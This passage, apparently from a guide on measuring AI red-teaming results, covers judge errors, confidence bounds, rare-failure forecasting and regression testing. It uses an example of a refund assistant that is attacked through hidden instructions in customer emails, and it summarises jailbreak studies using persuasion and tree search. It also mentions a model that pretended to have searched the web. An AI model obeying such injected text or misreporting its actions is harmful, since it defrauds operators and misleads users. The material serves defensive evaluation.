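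The 83% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model gave dangerous help. The two studies used different judges, and some of the 160 requests were harmless to begin with. Repeated attempts also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, about 39% of requests that get 50 harmless replies will be flagged at least once. High temperatures can make text incoherent, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges can mistake nonsense for compliance. The experiment is better evidence that the success rate depends heavily on the number of attempts.

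In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly varied replies to each request, it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe once each had given about 1,000 replies per request.

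With 10,000 replies per request, a judge with a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand would by itself make about 63% of requests look successful. The judge's false alarm rate must have been lower than that on Olmo-3-7B's replies, because the figure for that model was only 17.9%. The rate could still have been higher on another model's replies. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that errors by the judge can distort their estimates.

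An average success rate also doesn't determine how much attackers gain by repeating an attack. Suppose two assistants each give in to 0.5% of fraudulent emails. The first has a 0.5% chance of giving in each time it receives any of these emails, so 39% of them would work within 100 attempts. The second always gives in to one email in 200 and never to the others, so resending an email gains the fraudster nothing. The retailer can tell the two apart by sending each email many times and recording its success rate.

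The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A fraudster who learns from each refusal will succeed more often than it predicts, as the adaptive attacks showed. But if the retailer limits attempts by passing a conversation to staff after five refusals, the overall chance of success at 0.5% per attempt falls from 39% to about 2.5%, provided the fraudster can't start again from a new address.

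### When the judge is wrong

Chouldechova and colleagues express the effect of judge errors in one equation:

rate = TPR·*a* + FPR·(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true probability that an attack succeeds, and the rate on the left is the success rate the judge will report on average. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it labels as successes.

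Suppose the retailer's judge detects 60% of false refunds and raises a false alarm on 2% of failed attacks. If 5% of attacks really succeed, the reported rate will be 0.6 × 5% + 0.02 × 95% = 4.9%. This is close to the true rate only because the missed frauds and the false alarms nearly cancel out. If the team then repairs the assistant and the true rate falls to 1%, the reported rate will be 0.6 × 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 2.6%. The repair prevents four fifths of the successful attacks, but the reported rate falls by less than half.

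If the team knows both error rates, it can solve the equation for the true rate: *a* = (rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). For the repaired assistant, this gives (2.58% − 2%)/(60% − 2%) = 1%. When successes are rare, a small error in the false positive rate can change this result substantially. If the false positive rate were 2.5% instead of 2%, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 0.14%.

Attack success rates for two systems may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half the attacks on each system succeed and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge recognizes 90% of successful attacks on the first system and 76% on the second, but wrongly counts 30% of failed attacks as successes on the first and 16% on the second.

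A judge's errors in deciding which attacks succeeded can reverse a ranking of systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a 24% success rate on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. They therefore recommend measuring a judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

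To measure how often the judge catches false refunds, the retailer's team needs cases in which it already knows the answer, and payment records can settle most of them. The team must include replies that the judge passed, because checking only the flagged ones reveals false alarms but not missed frauds. It also needs enough successful attacks for a precise estimate. If the judge catches 30 out of 50 known false refunds, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

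### The upper bound from a clean result

Suppose the judge is perfect, the 500 prompts are independent, and each attack succeeds with the same probability *p*. The chance of no successes is then (1 − *p*)^500, which falls as *p* rises and reaches 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in 20. For a clean result, dividing three by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound.

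After this clean result, the true attack success rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.6%, which is six times the 0.1% the retailer wants to stay below. To lower the upper bound to 0.1%, the retailer would need a clean result from 2,995 independent trials.

The upper bound on the attack success rate rises if the judge misses some successful attacks. If the judge recognises only 60% of them, the 0.6% bound from 500 clean trials covers only the successes it would have caught. The bound on all successes is then 0.6%/0.6, or about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 5,000 clean trials. A clean result is evidence that the judge raises few false alarms, since a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies would flag about ten in 500, but it doesn't show how many successes the judge misses.

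Repetition within the library usually matters more. If the ten variants of each base request always succeed or fail together, the run contains only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 5.8%.

| Assumption | Independent trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 prompts are independent and the judge is perfect | 500 | 0.6% |
| The judge misses 40% of successes | 500 | 1.0% |
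| The ten variants of a request succeed or fail together | 50 | 5.8% |
| The variants succeed or fail together, and the judge misses 40% of requests in all ten variants | 50 | 9.7% |

The last row applies only if the judge makes the same mistake on every variant. If its misses are independent, it will almost certainly detect at least one of ten successes, and the bound stays near 5.8%. A judge that classifies every refusal-sounding email as a refusal may well make the same mistake each time.

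### Prompts that partly resemble each other

Most libraries fall between fully independent and fully repetitive. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research called the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per request and ρ measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). With ten variants and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends calculating the formal bound with a statistical model of the clusters.

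Under the same approximation, adding variants soon helps very little. With 50 base requests and ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of variants would be equivalent to only 50/0.1 = 500 independent trials, so the retailer could never reach 2,995 by adding variants alone. With ten variants per request, it would need about 570 different base requests.

The retailer can't estimate ρ from a clean run, because every prompt had the same result. It could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the assistant that sometimes failed, or from a deliberately weakened copy. If it has neither, it should report the bounds for both 500 and 50 trials.

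Kaur's example of how easily readers can lose track of the unit is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful replies in four cases among 328 prompts. If the prompts are the unit, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per reply, which is closer to what users experience. In a preliminary review of nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure of harm for which the developer gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials.

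### How far a clean result should change the odds

An upper bound shows which rates remain plausible, but a manager who already has some opinion of the assistant may want to know how much to change it. Kaur's answer is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. Let the unacceptable harm rate be *p*ᵤ and the acceptable one *p*ₛ. For a clean result in *n* independent trials, the ratio is:

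Λ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]^*n*

The manager multiplies the earlier odds that the rate is unacceptable by Λ. A clean result on 500 prompts is strong evidence if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, because Λ is about 0.08 and even odds fall to about 1 to 12. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is about 0.78 and the same result is almost no evidence, lowering the probability that the assistant has the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

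Kaur also calculates how often a system with a given harm rate would pass a test with no failures, and calls this the false-certification probability.

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 5,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
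| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These percentages are the chances that a system passes the test. A system that fails once in a thousand attempts would pass a 520-prompt test more often than not, but one that fails once in a hundred would almost never pass. To work out the chance that a system that passed is unsafe, the manager also needs to know how likely it was to be unsafe before the test.

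Kaur uses this contrast to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. A few hundred good prompts can be enough for common harms, but very rare ones soon require more prompts than any reasonable budget allows. Suppose a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and wants a clean result to halve the odds that harm occurs at a given rate rather than at half that rate. This is impossible if the given rate is below about 1.4 harms in 100,000 attempts. Kaur concludes that in such cases developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

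The paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and readers can check it with a calculator. The harm rates are assumed, so the calculations show what a test could detect at each rate, but not which rate a real system has. The required sample size also depends on which rates the test must tell apart. Distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from 0.05% takes about twice as many prompts as distinguishing 0.1% from practically zero.

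### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

How small Λ has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur defines *L* as the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and *O* as the odds, before the test, that the system is unsafe. To minimise the expected cost, the developer should release only if Λ is at most:

τ = 1/(*L* × *O*)

Suppose the retailer estimates that launching with the higher fraud rate would cost 20 times as much as an unnecessary delay, and it starts from even odds. The threshold is then 1/20, or 0.05, and the retailer needs about 5,990 independent trials without a success to distinguish a fraud rate of 0.1% from 0.05%. If earlier evidence had already reduced the odds of the higher rate to 1 to 4, the threshold would be 0.2 and about 3,220 trials would be enough.

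The requirement rises quickly for worse harms. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as a delay. A clean result from 915 prompts would meet the regulator's threshold at a harm rate of 1%, but it would take 92,097 prompts at a rate of 0.01%.

The retailer has to estimate its own costs and earlier odds to use the formula. Managers with different estimates will reach different thresholds, and a manager who wants to launch can choose estimates that favor launching. The team should therefore write down its estimates before it sees the results. The formula also compares only releasing and waiting, but the retailer could launch with a lower refund limit, which would reduce the cost of a mistake and the amount of evidence it needs.

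### Positive controls and discrimination

The calculations so far treat each prompt as a trial, but skilled testers work in campaigns, choosing each message based on the last reply. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, so an expert who sends 100 connected emails has one result. A second independent result requires starting again, for instance with a different tester who hasn't seen the first tester's notes.

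Kaur weighs a failed campaign by comparing its chance of success against an unsafe system with its chance of success against an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, an unsafe system survives 10% of campaigns and an acceptable one survives 90%, so a single failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A static library aimed at a harm rate of one in a thousand would need about 4,400 prompts to provide the same evidence.

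Now suppose the campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 85% of the time against acceptable ones. A failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure of the first kind. If both chances were 90%, a failure would provide no evidence. Kaur concludes that the value of a test depends on discrimination, meaning how well it separates unsafe systems from acceptable ones, and that a high attack success rate isn't enough.

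A team can measure the first probability with a positive control. The retailer could make a copy of its assistant that pays refunds without checking for a return, then have several testers attack it without telling them which version they have. If nine out of ten campaigns end in a false refund, the estimate is 90%. With only ten campaigns, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 56%, a failed campaign against the real assistant would divide the odds by about two instead of nine.

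The second probability is harder to measure because the team needs a system it already knows is acceptable. For the refund assistant, the team could use a copy that can only draft refunds for a person to approve. Any success the judge records against this copy is a false alarm. But the copy is stricter than the real assistant needs to be, so its false-alarm rate may be lower than the rate at which a campaign would succeed against an acceptable system that still allows some fraud. When nobody can estimate this probability, Kaur suggests using an upper limit, which gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

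A control must also resemble the real assistant. A copy that gives in to the first request will make weak testers look effective, so the retailer should plant several flaws, including subtle ones. If the real assistant recognises tests and the control doesn't, a failed attack campaign will seem to prove more than it does.

Kaur leaves open how the method's limits change when attacks are adaptive. The impossibility result assumes independent trials with a fixed chance of finding the harm. A tester who learns during the search might find a rare flaw in far fewer attempts than random sampling. Kaur suspects, but doesn't prove, that some adaptive methods would face a tighter limit, for instance if the target follows a single strategy of good behaviour whenever it detects a test. The result is therefore a strong argument against using static prompts to certify a system against very rare harms,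 but a weaker argument against skilled red teaming.

### Whether the prompts resemble real messages

These bounds apply only to the kinds of messages tested. A clean result does not bound the harm from other kinds of messages unless the team can justify extending the result to them.

Kaur measured how far benchmark prompts are from ordinary messages by comparing HarmBench and AdvBench, another collection of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user messages from the public collection LMSYS-Chat-1M. Software scored how similar the texts were, once by their words and once by a model's representation of their meaning. The average similarity among the benchmark prompts was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, but between benchmark prompts and user messages it was only 0.057 and 0.055.

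This shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, as expected for collections of harmful requests. The comparison doesn't show whether they also differ from real attacks, because most people in it weren't attacking anything. Kaur acknowledges this limit and notes that no large public collection of real attack traffic seems to exist. The retailer's records of past refund fraud may be a better source, although those fraudsters were writing to deceive human staff, not an AI system.

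Resemblance also has to be quite close, because small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. In one example, Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The most successful rewording raised the chance to 19%. That is the worst of 25 results, so it isn't typical, but an attacker can also try many wordings and use the one that works best.

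### Forecasting failures too rare to count

A developer can learn more from a clean result by estimating how likely each prompt was to produce a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. Two prompts may both fail when tried once, but one that succeeds once in a thousand tries is far riskier than one that succeeds once in a billion. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

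Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a 0.1% chance of success, and the riskiest in a thousand has a 1% chance. The method takes the negative natural logarithm of each chance, which gives 6.9 and 4.6. The second number is two thirds of the first. If the pattern continues, the number falls to 3.1 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and about 2.0 for the riskiest in 100,000, so the forecast chances of success are 4.6% and 13%. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in a test instead of two, and justify it with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

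Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 had a 0.5% chance instead of 1%, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 would be about 4% instead of 13%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, so the researchers could compare forecasts from a small sample with results from a larger one. When they used 900 requests to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, but the average error across all their settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a system look safer than it is.

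Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence containing the instructions. This was a convenient substitute for harm, but it misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled full replies and searched them for a revealing keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

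The method assumes that the test and the deployment draw requests from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues also checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, and a forecast for billions of messages would extrapolate well beyond that range. The retailer could reasonably use the method to predict how often ordinary customers will receive a rude reply, but not what a determined fraudster will achieve.

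Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force requires sampling many replies. Angell and colleagues reduced the number by making an unsafe version of the model. They calculated how the model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless examples, then shifted that activity in the harmful direction while the model wrote. The altered model produced harmful replies more often, so they corrected for this afterwards. If it was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counted as a thousandth of a success. This technique, called importance sampling, gave estimates similar to brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 replies, it could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand.

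The technique requires access to the model's weights, so the retailer can't use it on a model that a provider runs. The experiments covered only single messages to models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues had some success using their estimates to predict the worst results on "unseen" requests, but they chose those requests at random from 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests. Most of the unseen requests were probably rewordings of ones already in the test, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new customers' requests.

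*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. It divides a rare event into several more common steps. Suppose one prompt in ten produces a reply of more than 1,000 words. The software then explores prompts of that kind and finds that one in ten of them produces more than 5,000 words. Among those, one in five produces more than 20,000. The probability of a reply that long is therefore 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/5, or one in 500, and the software can estimate it without relying on such replies turning up by chance.

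Eshra and colleagues tried the method on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sometimes with as few as 200 prompts. They measured only excessively long replies and, on the open-weight models, repetitive ones. The software generated the prompts by combining word fragments, and the researchers state that the probabilities aren't estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They confirmed the method's accuracy only for events common enough to count directly.

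The method also needs a scale for how close a reply comes to failure. A refund either happens or doesn't, so the retailer would have to define stages, such as failing to ask for proof, promising a refund and calling the payment tool. The estimate will miss any frauds that skip the early stages.

### Checking a forecast after release

The most direct way to forecast ordinary failures is to replay real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested this on four releases of GPT-5 models. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. A judge model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies. After release, the researchers ran the same judge on real conversations to check the forecasts. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

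Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. It did worse on one kind of deception, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

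The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This supports the retailer's decision to put effort into a faithful staging copy.

Williams and colleagues also tested a much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and it did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Where rates had changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories, and those changes matter most when deciding whether a new model is safe to release. The judge was the same before and after release, so agreement between the two rates doesn't show that the judge was right about either.

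Replaying conversations can still miss very rare harms. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%). They suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for this in the estimate, much as importance sampling does, but they haven't yet tested this approach in this setting.

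The retailer could replay 3,000 unrelated customer emails from the past year in staging. If the assistant handles all of them correctly and the judge misses nothing, the retailer can put a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.1% on the assistant's error rate for emails of that kind. That bound doesn't apply to hostile emails, because nobody wrote last year's messages to deceive an AI assistant. The retailer still needs independent attack campaigns to test those, and a positive control to show that the testers could have found the fraud.

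## Regression red teaming after release

The retailer's sixth and last premise is that nothing relevant changes during the three months its claim covers. Something usually does change, such as when the model provider releases a new version, someone adds a line to the system prompt, or a seller rewrites a product description. Regression red teaming means repeating known attacks after such a change to check whether the assistant has become more vulnerable. Software engineers call a fault a regression when an update breaks something that used to work.

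A regression run repeats known attacks, so it can't reveal a trick that nobody has recorded. To search for new flaws, testers invent attacks that nobody has yet tried on the assistant. An operator who monitors real traffic for signs of abuse can detect a fraud only after someone attempts it, whereas the team can do a regression run before a change reaches customers.

### Turning an attack into a test

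*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhiyin Zhou, 2026) divides red teaming into two stages. Testers first explore the system until they find prompts that make it break a rule on safety, privacy or scope. They then turn some of the successful attacks into reproducible tests and add them to a regression suite, which also contains core tasks that must keep working. Whenever the system changes, software runs the suite and compares the results with those of the previous version. The team then accepts the change, fixes it and tests again, or returns to the earlier version. The framework is practical advice based on earlier research, regulators' expectations and experience with an assistant on a clinical research platform, and its effectiveness still needs to be measured.

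Suppose one of the retailer's testers gets 180 euros with the kettle email, in which a hidden sentence claims that the warehouse has approved a refund. To reproduce the attack, the team needs the email, the order, the warehouse records and the assistant's settings, and it has to restore all of them before each run. Otherwise the attack may fail on a second run only because the payment service has already refunded that order. The test also needs a rule for passing, for example that the payment records show no refund without a warehouse scan. Before repairing the flaw, the team should confirm that the assistant fails the new test. If the flawed assistant passes, the test doesn't reproduce the attack, and a later pass won't be evidence of a repair.

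Zhou checks each new version for broken constraints, such as weaker refusals or newly leaked data, rather than for identical text. For the retailer, a politer refusal therefore counts as the same result, and a false refund of 179 euros as the same failure as one of 180.

### What should trigger a rerun

Zhou would rerun the suite after a change to the model or its provider, the prompt templates, the way the system ranks retrieved documents, or a major part of the document collection. The retailer's assistant can also spend money, so a change to its safeguards, tools or permissions should prompt a rerun too.

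| Change | How it could reopen the refund fraud |
|---|---|
| Model version | The new model accepts a customer's claim of approval that the old one questioned |
| System prompt | A new line tells the assistant to settle complaints quickly |
| Safeguards | Someone loosens the filter because it blocked honest customers |
| Tools and permissions | The payment tool starts accepting partial refunds and no longer checks for a scan |
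| Retrieved data | A new help page says that customers needn't return broken kettles |
| Silent change by the provider | The model behaves differently under the same name |

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested web-search assistants by adding one unreliable page to the genuine results. When the models received fewer results, the planted page led to more unsafe answers. A developer might well make that change to save money without thinking of it as a security change. The surrounding software also mattered. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attacks succeeded in 90.5% of cases when the model received the results of one fixed search, in 77.8% when it could decide when to search, and in 57.4% when it worked inside a program for longer research.

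Retrieved data are harder to control because people outside the company can change them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists poisoned and outdated documents among the typical weaknesses of systems that retrieve text. The retailer can't rerun 500 tests whenever a seller edits a description, but it can run the tests for hidden instructions on a schedule and the whole suite when it adds a new source such as product reviews.

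### Changes that nobody announces

A provider can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes that case and a later one, in which Anthropic reported in 2025 that three bugs had affected Claude Sonnet 4 while its interface stayed the same. One bug misrouted up to 16% of requests.

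Chishti and colleagues also ran a small study. They wrote 25 programming prompts on authentication, data validation and structured output, and entered each one by hand three to five times in the web interfaces of seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed stable, but output for tasks in JSON, a format that other programs read, changed more. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next, which the researchers took as a sign of an unannounced change.

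That single failure is weak evidence, because identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another. Most of the other comparisons were between models with different names, and none of the prompts was an attack. The study is more useful for showing why a team should keep results for different tasks separate. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden the trouble with JSON, because the database code was stable.

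If the provider doesn't announce changes, the retailer has to test on a schedule. Suppose a change makes the assistant fail 12 of its 500 tests. A random daily sample of 20 tests has a 39% chance of including at least one of the 12. If the team uses different tests each day, the chance rises to 98% over a week. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. If a routing error sends 16% of requests to a vulnerable version, an attack that always works on that version has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Each test for a serious harm should therefore run several times.

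### Comparing two versions on the same tests

Suppose the provider releases a new model, and the retailer runs all 500 tests with both the old model and the new one. Twenty tests fail on both versions, all minor ones such as provoking a rude reply. Another 2 fail only on the old version, and 12 fail only on the new one. The failure rate has risen from 4.4% (22 of 500) to 6.4% (32 of 500).

The 486 tests with the same result on both versions don't show which version is worse, so the exact McNemar test uses only the other 14. If the versions were equally vulnerable, each of those 14 would be as likely to fail on the old version as on the new one, like a coin toss. The chance of two heads or fewer in 14 tosses is (1 + 14 + 91)/2^14, or 106/16,384, which is about 0.65%. An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is twice that,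 about 0.013.

If the team had compared only the two totals, as though it had run different tests on each version, a standard calculation would have given a p-value of about 0.16. Pairing is more sensitive because it controls for differences in difficulty between tests.

The calculation assumes that the 14 tests are independent. If the 12 new failures are variants of two base requests, and the 2 old failures that now pass are variants of a third, then results have changed on only three base requests, two for the worse and one for the better. That could easily happen by chance. A suite can also be too small to detect a modest decline. If nothing has improved, five new failures give a p-value of about 0.06, and six about 0.03.

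The retailer should decide whether to adopt the new model based on which failures changed, not on the p-value. One false refund among the 12 new failures is enough to hold the update if the team can reproduce it. If all 12 are rude replies and the 2 repaired tests were false refunds, the retailer might reasonably prefer the new model even though it fails more tests overall. Chishti and colleagues cite research by Echterhoff and colleagues showing that an updated model can do worse on particular tasks even when its average improves. They therefore propose a separate threshold for each category of risk. In their example, database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, structured output must follow the required format every time, and security tests allow no violations. They admit that they chose their own thresholds by intuition, and that it is still unclear how many runs are needed to call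 such a variable system stable.

A total can also stay the same while the assistant's behaviour changes a good deal. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a drift statistic that would show this:

D = Pr[g_old(*x*) ≠ g_new(*x*)]

Here g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for request *x*, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes. A team can estimate D on its regression suite. If 12 refund tests failed only on the old version and 12 only on the new one, the failure rate would not change, but D would be at least 24/500, or 4.8%.

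Abbas and colleagues use D to identify which requests someone should inspect. They don't treat a high value as a failure, because an update may improve outcomes. D misses any change in an answer's content that leaves the type of outcome the same, so it wouldn't show that the assistant had started to include another customer's address in otherwise normal replies. The same model can also respond differently to the same request, so the retailer needs a baseline, which it can get by running the old version twice. If 2% of outcomes differ between those runs, a D of 2.8% after an update is little evidence of change. The paper is conceptual and reports no test of D on a real system.

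### Three Claude models under the same attacks

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a study of eight model releases, points out that most safety research tests models at a single point in time. By contrast, Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compared Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

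The study began with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, malware and child safety. For most of the attacks, an uncensored open-weight model rewrote them. In one-shot persuasion, the model reframed a request once, for example as a question from a researcher, and received no feedback. In tree search, it tried several versions, developed the promising ones and dropped the rest. A third method refined one prompt over several rounds. The static attacks used fixed transformations such as encodings and role-play templates.

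One model scored the replies during the attack and flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from different companies then reviewed each flagged reply, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four of them rated the reply harmful. Franco added Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and ran only persuasion and tree search against it. The matched comparison therefore covers those two methods, with 15,652 attempts per model.

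| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, success rate | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-shot persuasion, success rate | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Static attacks, success rate | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Matched attempts that got a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, attempts with a reply only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
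| Persuasion, attempts with a reply only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fewer than half as many of the matched attacks succeeded against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8, but three times as many succeeded against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. Persuasion succeeded 33 times against Fable 5 and 597 times against Fable 5.1, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase.

The static attacks would have been a poor guide to the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they succeeded 80 times on Opus 4.8 and 17 times on Fable 5. A random sample of 300 of those attempts would have about a 60% chance of containing no successes on Opus 4.8 and about a 90% chance on Fable 5, so a small suite could easily have found no successes on either model. Franco didn't run the static attacks on Fable 5.1, so the study can't show whether a static suite would have missed that model's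 weakness to persuasion.

Part of the difference in tree search results comes from how often each model returned an empty reply. An empty reply can't be harmful, so attacks succeed less often against a model that returns many of them. Once Franco excluded empty replies, tree search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and somewhat more often against Fable 5.1. The gap in persuasion remained. The adjusted rates aren't strictly comparable, because each model replied to a different set of attempts. An empty reply protects an operator from a harmful answer, but an honest customer who gets one has to ask again.

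The newer release improved in some areas and got worse in others. Tree search's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. Persuasion's success rate on criminal and economic requests, the category closest to refund fraud, rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. A retailer that looked only at the totals would miss both changes.

The comparison between the two Fable models is weaker because the attacker changed. An uncensored version of Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, while the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1. The model that guided the tree search also changed. Some of the increase may therefore come from a better attacker. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the success rates by roughly the same factor, and shouldn't have made child-safety requests harder to exploit. The fall in child-safety failures suggests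 that the models differ. The argument about equal increases is weaker, because one-shot persuasion depends entirely on how well the attacker writes a single prompt, whereas tree search can make up for a poor start. Franco also supports that argument by stating that the gap in tree search was "exactly zero" once empty replies were excluded, which contradicts the 9.74% and 12.07% elsewhere in the paper.

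Franco acknowledges that running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but the study doesn't include that run. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible and its exact size uncertain. Even the direction is defensible only if the newer attacker isn't far more persuasive than the old one. The ranking also depends partly on how many judges had to agree. Fable 5 did best regardless, but Fable 5.1 did worse than Opus 4.8 only when at least three judges had to agree.

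These rates are for the models without an operator's system prompt, filters or monitoring, so the retailer can't use them as forecasts for its assistant. They are still a good reason to test again before changing versions. If the retailer changes its model and its attacker at the same time, it will have Franco's problem too, so it should keep the old assistant available long enough to attack both versions with the same attacker, budget and judge.

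In the study, Franco read a small sample of successful persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth of the replies opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before supplying what the attacker wanted. Zhou suggests that automated tests can look for refusal patterns and disclaimers, but a regression suite that checked for nothing else would pass many of these replies.

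### Why a fixed suite goes stale

After each failure, engineers change the assistant until the test passes. A year later, the suite consists mostly of attacks the team has already dealt with, so a perfect score shows little more than that the old repairs still hold. As with public attack libraries, the engineers may have blocked the recorded wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

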